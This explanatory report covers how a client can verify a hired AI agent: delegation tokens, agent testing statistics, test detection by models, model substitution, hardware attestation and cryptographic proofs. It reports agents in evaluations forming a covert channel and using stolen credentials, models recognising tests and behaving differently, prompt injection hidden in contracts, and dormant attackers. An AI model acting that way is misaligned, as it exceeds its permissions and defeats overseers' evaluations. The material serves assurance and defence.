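### Tokens that name both the principal and the agent

Most of the parts for such a record already exist as extensions to OAuth, in which an authorisation server, such as the manufacturer's login service, issues tokens. One extension, OAuth Token Exchange, lets a program swap one token for another that suits the next step. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693.

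The contract-review agent starts with a token that names the lawyer. It sends this to the authorisation server with a second token that proves its own identity, and states which service it wants to reach. If the server's policy allows the request, it issues a new token that names the lawyer as the subject and the agent as the actor. The summariser and the translator can each repeat the exchange. By the time the translator reaches the document store, the contents of its token might look like this:

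```json
{
  "sub": "lawyer@manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://documents.manufacturer.example",
  "scope": "read",
  "exp": 1796460000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "translator.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "summariser.example",
      "act": { "sub": "contract-review.manufacturer.example" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the lawyer, `aud` is the only service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time. The outermost `act` identifies the agent now using the token, and earlier agents are nested inside it.

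RFC 8693 treats those earlier agents as information only. The store can log them, but it must base its decision on the current actor and the main fields of the token. If the manufacturer wants to bar a particular vendor from the chain, its authorisation server has to refuse the vendor's request for an exchange. The standard also permits tokens that leave out the actor, which would bring back the shared-login problem.

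Exchanges are harder to arrange between companies than within one. The manufacturer's server has to recognise a translator that has no account there, and the translator's software has to support the exchange. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* reports that Uber built a system with an exchange at every hop, carrying the chain from the human through to the tool. Okta, which sells an alternative, adds that most companies could never build this themselves. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, which draws on another vendor's blog, calls delegation over several hops the unresolved hard problem.

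A dishonest or careless agent can also leave its subcontractors out of the record. If the summariser opens the annex under its own name and forwards the text to the translator, the translator never needs a token. The store's log would then correctly show that the summariser opened the annex, but not that the translator read it.

### Permissions that can only narrow

A token that names every agent doesn't by itself limit what they can do. For that, each agent must pass on no more permission than it received. If P stands for the set of actions open to each party, the rule is:

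P(translator) ⊆ P(summariser) ⊆ P(contract-review agent) ⊆ P(lawyer)

The lawyer might be able to read and edit every contract in the department, while the contract-review agent can only read this agreement and its annexes. The summariser might get the Italian annex for an hour, and the translator might get it for ten minutes. If the translator turned out dishonest, the manufacturer would have exposed only that annex.

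Token exchange doesn't guarantee this narrowing, because what each new token allows depends on the authorisation server's policy. Ordinary OAuth permissions are often broad labels such as "read", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission for one action on one resource. NIST also points to Transaction Tokens, a specification intended to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain so that authority shrinks as agents delegate it.

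Authority can be limited to a single use. In an example from Biometric Update, an employee called Emily asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. After she confirms the exact request, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. If the connection fails and the agent submits the same request again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. Emily has to confirm again for a different dashboard. Her approval proves little if the assistant can click the confirmation button itself, so the article recommends a passkey or a biometric check for riskier requests.

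An agent with narrow permissions has to stop and ask whenever it needs to do something they don't cover. NIST warns that people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, so tighter limits on the agents could make the lawyer's approval less meaningful. One remedy is for the user to approve a plan of actions in advance, though this works less well when the agent discovers what it needs only along the way, as the summariser did with the annex.

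### Binding and revoking credentials

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anybody who has a copy. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, an investigation by the research organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had set up a communication channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared the access details with one another.

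A method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a copied token much less useful. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key. With each request, the agent sends a short proof that includes the web address and the time, signed with its private key. The document store rejects the token if the proof is missing or was signed with another key, so the summariser could not reuse a token meant for the translator. DPoP would have closed only one route in the Hugging Face attack, since the agents also exploited software vulnerabilities.

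Another approach is to keep credentials away from the agent and have a separate program, or proxy, attach them to each outgoing request. Thakker warns in Help Net Security that a proxy that does this for any request is itself a confused deputy. If the proxy forwards the caller's own token to the next agent, the token can be stolen at any hop.

Revocation means cancelling a permission before it expires. It takes effect at once only if the document store checks each request with the authorisation server. A store that checks only the signature and the expiry time will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, which is one reason to make tokens last minutes rather than months. In a chain, RFC 8693 doesn't automatically link a new token to the one it came from. If the manufacturer cancelled the lawyer's original token, the translator's could keep working unless the manufacturer's engineers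 had linked the two.

Companies also have to remember to revoke the authority they give agents. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists unused credentials and identities left behind by retired agents as risks. The group also lists "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow while its level of authorisation stays the same.

### Signed mandates for purchases

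If an agent's purchase is disputed weeks later, the shop and the bank may need proof that the buyer permitted it. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide this proof through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a buyer has authorised.

The original design has three kinds of mandate. If the buyer is present, the shop fixes the items and the price, and the buyer signs a cart mandate for exactly that purchase. If the agent will shop alone, the buyer signs an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The bank and the card network receive a payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

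The lawyer could sign an intent mandate that lets the contract-review agent spend up to €40 on clause summaries before Friday. The summariser's vendor could then check the signature and the limits without relying on the agent's account of what the lawyer wanted. But a purchase can meet every condition in the mandate and still be a poor one, because conditions about price and timing are much easier to check than conditions about quality.

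A valid mandate is evidence in a dispute, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a discussion of liability at Authenticate 2026, an industry conference. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. The panel noted that existing law on delegation was written for human representatives such as estate agents.

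### NIST's ten tenets and the competing drafts

NIST is trying to turn these separate techniques into a common design. It began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and received about 650 responses by email. According to Biometric Update, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at Authenticate 2026 that more respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

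On 27 October 2026, Booth, two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should become involved when the stakes rise. A record that the agent cannot alter should show what it did and reveal any tampering.

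The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. Hidden text in the supply agreement might cause the summariser's AI model to request another customer's file. A separate program that follows fixed rules and doesn't read the agreement should then refuse the request. NIST considers that stopping a confused deputy requires combining several tenets: delegation, least privilege, separate policy, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

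NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, and then a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* mentions one demonstration, outlined in September, that would identify and authorise agents in software development.

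The project may be slow to help with agents like the clause summariser. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the concept paper did not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. The early results will probably be more useful for controlling the manufacturer's own contract-review agent.

Other proposals are circulating as Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the IETF. They are not standards, and they expire within six months unless renewed. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes that an agent prove its identity by signing a random challenge within five minutes. The checker must compare the key with one it already has on record, as with a signed agent card. Several other drafts use the abbreviation AIP.

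Fane's draft for A2A has the receiving agent check the delegating agent's identity and whether that agent has declared that it can delegate. The check covers only one handover, so the translator would not learn about the lawyer from it. The draft leaves the use of permissions to a companion proposal.

### What a complete trace leaves open

If every company in the chain adopted all of these measures, the translator's token would name the lawyer and every agent in between, allow access to one annex for ten minutes, and be useless to anybody else. But the translator could still leave the word "not" out of a liability clause, and the summariser, with its own valid permission to read the annex, could keep a copy.

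Neither would break an access rule, because the lawyer's permission covers opening the annex, and the store can't monitor what happens to the text afterwards. Thakker similarly writes in Help Net Security that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access.

The trace would still help after a leak, since the manufacturer would know which companies had opened the annex and could question them first. It would help much less with the missing "not", because the log entry for a bad translation looks the same as for a good one.

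## How much can be learned by testing an agent before hiring it?

Only a reader who knows what the clause says will notice a missing "not" in the translation. The manufacturer can set up such a check before hiring by giving the clause summariser some contracts that the manufacturer's lawyers have already analysed. This tests the agent's behaviour, whereas the A2A project's test software checks only whether an agent follows the protocol's message rules. A client can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim that its agent "passed testing" without knowing which kind of test it was.

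### What conformance tests cover

The A2A project publishes a compatibility kit that tests a live agent. According to the instructions in SkillsMP's *run-tck*, the tester supplies the agent's address, and the kit reports a result for each requirement in each of A2A's three message formats. An agent fails if it breaks a "must" rule but can still be compatible if it breaks a "should" rule. The kit skips optional features that the agent's card doesn't declare.

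A separate Integration Test Kit, a2aproject's *ITK* (2026), checks whether agents built with different software development kits (SDKs) can work together. It sends a nested instruction around a chain of agents and checks the trace that comes back. The tests cover ordinary messages, streamed updates, notifications and reconnection to a running task. In May 2026, tests for error handling and agent cards were still to be added.

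These tools find real faults. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* reports that the official Java SDK passes the compatibility kit in all three formats. Tests against other SDKs led its developers to fix several problems, including updates that went missing when an agent sent them in quick succession. But many vendors don't seem to check even their cards. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), an AI-generated survey of companies' public interfaces, found cards from 65 organisations, and a client that follows the standard could read only ten of them. Vendors get no response when they publish a card, so they may never learn that it is malformed.

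Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, tested the protocols as well as the software. They wrote 11 security principles, such as that an agent can't pass on more permission than it has and that every operation leaves a record. They then modelled five protocols, including A2A and MCP, in TLA+ and used software to search each model for ways to break the principles. The 55 combinations of principle and protocol produced 33 violations. For two of the protocols, the researchers replayed the failures in 42 tests on working SDKs and reference servers, and confirmed violations there too.

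Zheng and Zhang label those 33 violations to distinguish failures to follow a protocol's specification from gaps in the specification itself. MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but the reference SDK did no sanitising. A2A's specification doesn't cover limits to delegation, users' consent or audit records, so software can follow it exactly and still violate the researchers' principles on all three. In five further models that combined protocols, 20 of 21 safety properties failed. The models contain only two or three agents with two capabilities, so they can show that a weakness exists but can't show that a larger system has no others. The researchers are also withholding some findings while they report them to developers.

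### Testing the work itself

To test whether the summariser can read a contract, the legal department needs contracts that its lawyers have annotated, so that it can count how many liability caps, exceptions and deadlines the summaries get right. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. Annotation is therefore expensive, and the department will probably start with a few dozen contracts.

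Reid and colleagues also distinguish between being able to do a task and doing it consistently. An agent may catch a liability cap on Monday and miss it on Tuesday, so a useful test repeats each task several times.

A small test often can't show whether an agent is accurate enough to hire. If the summariser gets 45 of 50 contracts right, it scores 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 96 per cent. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for retesting agents, proposes three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required level and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the required level is 85 per cent, 45 out of 50 is inconclusive, so the department should test more contracts before deciding.

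Adversarial scenarios are used to test for misconduct. The lawyers could hide an instruction in a contract's small print and see whether the summariser obeys it. Kaur (2026), who works at a security firm's research lab, argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the value of such an attack depends on how well it separates risky systems from acceptable ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of risky systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. Resisting it once is as much evidence that an agent is acceptable as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts used to look for a one-in-a-thousand failure. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system provides no evidence, however often it succeeds.

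A simulated counterparty lets the tester see how an agent behaves over a whole job without risking anything real. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes such tests of customer-service agents at the bank Nubank. A batch of 100 simulated runs took under ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they reached customers. The tools that would normally change records returned invented responses in the right format, so the simulation didn't test the bank's systems. Nubank still bases its release decisions on results with live customers.

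The manufacturer could build a mock document store containing the annex that the summariser needs and some tempting files that it doesn't, then log which ones it opens. This test would catch an agent that opens unnecessary files, but not one that opens only the annex and keeps a copy.

### How much a clean run can prove

Suppose the summariser passes every test. Let p be its true failure rate, and assume that each test is an independent draw from the same kind of work it will do later. The probability of passing n tests in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on p, set that probability to 5 per cent:

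(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The table applies it to an agent that will handle 10,000 tasks a day.

| Tests passed, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
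| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days |

The agent's true failure rate could be zero, even though the 5,000 clean tests are also consistent with six failures a day. If the rate were above 0.06 per cent, the agent would pass 5,000 tests in a row less than one time in twenty, but the tests can't exclude much below that rate. A single failure in the 5,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.09 per cent. A certificate based on such tests can't rule out any more than the tests themselves do.

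A legal department can realistically test an agent on twenty contracts, but an agent that gets one in eight wrong could still pass them all. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and no legal department has annotated that many contracts. For one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives three billion. Accepting less confidence reduces the number only a little. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate of at most 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, and 95 per cent confidence takes 59.

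Kaur argues that this arithmetic also shows where tests work, so it is not a reason to dismiss them. A set of 520 prompts, the size of the well-known safety benchmark AdvBench, is more than enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent. The same set is nearly useless for telling one failure in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because a result with no failures is 77 per cent as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. So the manufacturer can learn from a few hundred prompts whether the summariser often drops exceptions, but not whether it leaks one contract in a million.

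### When the bound doesn't hold

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble the real work. Lawyers assembling a test will tend to pick tidy contracts they know well, and the bound then applies only to contracts like those. The real ones may include poor scans, Italian annexes and amendments that contradict each other.

Human review can distort the evidence in a similar way. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals. Ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent, even if the evidence has no other flaws. If a reviewer was rejecting the bad actions, the clean runs are evidence about the reviewer, but the operator needs to know how often the agent fails when nobody is reviewing it.

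Tests also have to be independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asks models 30 questions in six wordings each, and counts these as 30 independent units rather than 180, because answers to the same question tend to agree. Suppose the manufacturer's 5,000 tests were 50 clauses from each of 100 contracts. Clauses in one contract share a layout, a language and a drafter, so the summariser may get all of them right or all of them wrong. In the worst case, the department has only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.06 per cent to about 3 per cent, or 300 failures a day.

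An attacker who knows about the test is harder to account for, because they can stay dormant until the system passes. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can exclude such an attacker.

Even with no attacker, the agent may change after the test, because providers update models without renaming them. In a study that Kaplan cites, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

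A change of settings can matter as much as a new model. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all, and then measured their behaviour. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent, but with reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the share grew. The results show that a vendor who turns down an agent's reasoning to save money could bring out faults that were already there when the agent passed its tests. Kaplan caused the bad behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary updates have such effects.

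### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can often tell a test from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with newer tests and questions chosen separately for each model. In it, 12 models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding work.

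Li and colleagues scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, these scores measure how well models can detect tests, not how often they think about it unprompted.

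OpenAI found a starker difference between its usual tests and its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified records of its own earlier runs. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the runs in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

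Whether a model recognises a test would matter little if it behaved the same either way, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, reports that adding a sentence to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress signs that it recognised a test, the model became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

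Other results are more reassuring. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. Such statements are also uncommon in some settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5 per cent of their reasoning traces under every condition. This low rate is only weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without writing so.

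The two experiments that changed what a model believed about its situation both found that behaviour can shift. They are better evidence than counts of what models wrote, but they don't show how large the shift would be for an agent summarising contracts. The shift seems more likely to affect the agent's conduct, such as whether it opens files it doesn't need, than its reading skill. Kaplan reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

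A dishonest vendor could use ordinary software to send requests from new accounts to an expensive model and switch to a cheap one after the first invoice, so it doesn't need a model that recognises tests.

### Making the test look like the job

The legal department can make its tests harder to spot by opening an ordinary account and mixing annotated contracts, unannounced, into a stream of routine, low-risk work with the same wording and file formats. Testing and hiring then overlap, because the department has to give the summariser some real work before it knows whether the summariser is any good. This method also catches a vendor that performs well only for new customers.

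Keeping the test contracts and their answers private stops a vendor from preparing for them. But the vendor may store any contract it receives, so a contract is only sure to be secret the first time it is used. Privacy also does little to stop an agent from recognising that it is being tested. In a comparison by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's private tests as easily as the public ones.

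Tests drawn from real traffic work better. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real traffic. The researchers used the replies to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92 per cent of comparable cases, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts.

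The forecasts of actual rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for a form of overclaiming in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues also point out that simulation can miss rare failures, since a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of one million.

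OpenAI could do this because it owns the traffic. The manufacturer has old contracts, but using them would mean sending confidential documents to a vendor it hasn't yet vetted. Replacing the names and prices would reduce that risk. The manufacturer could also use public material. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 still gave useful forecasts, with typical errors of 2.4 times the true rate, compared with 1.75 times for recent private data. Companies publish some commercial contracts, but the summariser's model may have seen them in training.

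These tests cover only the version of the agent that was tested, so the department also has to retest each new version. Kaplan's method puts the same questions to the model before and after a change and compares the answers in pairs. It also compares two samples from the unchanged model to measure how much answers differ by chance. This requires a fixed set of questions, which conflicts with the advice to use each secret contract only once. A department could keep one fixed set for detecting change and add a few fresh contracts each time to catch a vendor that has learned the fixed set.

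The department can retest the agent with far fewer than 5,000 tests. If an update has broken one task in a hundred, 299 independent tests give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The agent's model can change while its agent card stays the same, so the department must either retest on a schedule or find a way to check which model is running.

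## Can a client confirm which model and code a remote agent runs?

Suppose the clause summariser passes the legal department's tests in March, and in April the vendor replaces its AI model with a cheaper one but leaves the agent card unchanged. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution, in which a provider covertly uses a different model from the one it advertises. The provider may do this to save money or to reroute requests when the advertised model is busy. It may also quantise the model, which means storing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) less precisely so that it needs less memory. If the vendor rents its model from another company, that company may make the swap without the vendor knowing.

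Tools can change in the same way. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) describe MCP tools that change after a user approves them, and servers that revert to an older version with known faults. Of the three security benchmarks they compared, one partly covers changes after approval and none covers reverting to an older version.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent with valid credentials can still be running a compromised model. To check the model, the client can compare the agent's answers with those of a reference model, ask for a signed report from the processor, or ask for a mathematical proof. Of these, only comparing answers can work without the vendor's help.

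### Comparing answers with a reference model

The simplest check is to ask the agent which model it runs. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer but not their size. A one-line system prompt (standing instructions that the operator adds to every request) often made them claim to be another company's model.

Statistical tests try to identify a model from the text it produces. In earlier work, trained classifiers distinguished different models' writing with about 98 per cent accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues asked similar classifiers to distinguish a model from its quantised copy, they scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores were no more useful, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and a quantised copy scored 77.8. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send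 only those to the genuine model.

Honest providers complicate the comparison, because they run the same model with different settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, then uses a private copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. For an answer made of tokens (words or word fragments), the score is:

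z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, which is higher when the model gave that token a lower probability. Hₜ is the model's average surprisal at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. A change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature (a setting for randomness) that best centres them on zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote some of them. The threshold comes from simulated honest providers with 16 to 19 different configurations.

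The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 real services that appeared honest. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but used a substitute to answer one request in ten. Each audit used 200 requests.

| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
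| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, the test caught at most 7 per cent of providers on longer answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor (GPU).

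This test would be hard to use on the summariser. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, which rules out closed models. Agents also normally have their own system prompts. When a Qwen service added a system prompt, Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones. A client that doesn't know the summariser's instructions could easily mistake their effect for a swapped model.

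A cooperative provider can supply numerical traces as well as text. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a compact encoding of the largest values in the model's internal state. The checker recomputes those values with the same model and accepts small differences. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), such methods work when the checker has the weights, the full input and the random seed used to choose the words. A client of a closed model never has these.

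### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. The processor can then report what it loaded there:

1. As the program loads, the processor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. This is the measurement.
2. The client sends a random number, which prevents the vendor from reusing an old report.
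3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that should never leave the hardware. The report can also include a hash of the client's request and the agent's answer.
4. The client checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker or cloud company, and compares the measurement with the approved value.

A match shows that the approved program ran in genuine protected hardware and, if the report includes the summary's hash, that the program produced this summary. The manufacturer no longer has to trust the vendor's account of its software, but it must trust the chip maker, the firmware and anyone with physical access to the machine.

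The protection slows a busy server only slightly. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, it reduced throughput by about 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and 15 per cent with one. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) measured the further time needed to hash a model and its inputs and outputs and sign the results. With Llama 3.1 8B, a session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227, and a single prompt took 43 seconds instead of 15. Hashing took about 27 seconds in both cases, so it is a smaller share of the total time in a long session.

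*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applied attestation to a working agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The processor measured a public safety filter and the program around it, while the agent's own instructions stayed private. Filtering and answering took 25 to 38 per cent longer, and the attestation report added a tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one that could run the agent without protection. The checks caught every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the report or the answer.

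But the attestation did not cover the agent itself or its model, GPT-5.1, which ran on another company's computers. In Jin and colleagues' tests, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, missed 46 per cent of the unsafe content, and they warn that proving a filter ran does not prove safety. The manufacturer should therefore ask what a measurement covers. If the summariser sends contracts to an outside model, attesting the summariser's program can show where the contract went, but not which model read it.

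### Who has access to the machine?

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke hardware attestation with a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. By watching the encrypted memory traffic, they extracted an attestation key from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign attestation reports for programs running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer.

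Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection, and Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the memory encryption in current processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for new hardware as unrealistic and proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the processor's report. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract a root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

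The physical attack is especially relevant when the manufacturer hires a stranger's agent, because it wants protection from the vendor. A vendor that owns its servers has the physical access needed to forge a report, but one that rents them from a large cloud company would need help from someone at that company. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in one. The manufacturer would be sensible to demand evidence of the processor's location along with the measurement.

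### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the client does not have to trust the hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After each answer, the vendor computes a proof that the committed model produced it from the client's request. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the client learns nothing else about the weights.

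*NanoZK* (2026) does this layer by layer. An AI model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms numbers and passes the result to the next. The vendor proves separately that each layer's output follows from its input and its committed weights. Each proof includes hashes of the layer's input and output. The client checks that each layer's output hash matches the next layer's input hash, so the vendor can't skip or replace a layer.

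These proofs take much longer to make than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper's own method takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run and 12 milliseconds to check it, but it examines only sampled paths through the model and reveals the weights along them.

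Most full proofs also describe a simplified model that uses whole numbers, while the real one uses decimals with rounding. Song points out that the two can diverge on long texts, and an honest vendor then can't produce a proof. In Song's system, published in November 2026, the vendor runs the real model normally, records its intermediate values, and later proves a random sample of the steps. If a share b of the work is wrong, the probability that k sampled steps all look correct is:

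(1 − b)ᵏ

If half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is about 1 in 4 × 10³¹. The chance has to be that small because a dishonest vendor could retry privately until it got a set of samples that missed the errors. The system takes three such sets, 315 samples in all. In a lighter mode with 153 samples, one proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Checking a proof of that size takes about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet shown that this fast version keeps the weights hidden.

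Under the default settings, a vendor could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass every time. Lowering this limit to 10 per cent takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song chose the defaults to catch common ways of saving money, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, but they would not stop a vendor from deleting the word "not" from one clause.

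*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a different limit, which is that a vendor with secret weights can choose them so that a model that looks large does only the work of a small one. The proofs remain valid because the answers do follow from the committed weights. This would matter most to a client paying for a model's size. The manufacturer mainly cares about good summaries, so it could test the committed model and ignore the vendor's claims about its size.

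### Making a test result lapse when the code changes

A hash is useful only if the client knows something about the program it identifies. The summariser's code is private, so the manufacturer learns very little from seeing its hash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a remedy in which an auditor inspects the code and ties the findings to its hash. This also ties any attested output from the same code to the audit.

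Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that does this for test results. It could work for the summariser's model as follows:

1. A laboratory sends its annotated contracts and scoring program, both encrypted, to a TEE. The vendor sends its encrypted model. Neither can see what the other sent.
2. The tests run inside the TEE. The processor signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the scoring program and the contracts to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.
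3. Before the manufacturer uses the summariser, another TEE retrieves the statement and hashes the model that the vendor has loaded. If the hashes differ, the TEE stops.
4. Each summary comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the request and the score.

If the vendor switches models in April, the March score stops applying immediately, even if nobody notices the change. This would fix a weakness in the skill attestations that Lotfi and colleagues proposed, which, as described, don't name a software version. The method also keeps the test contracts secret from the vendor, so the laboratory can reuse them.

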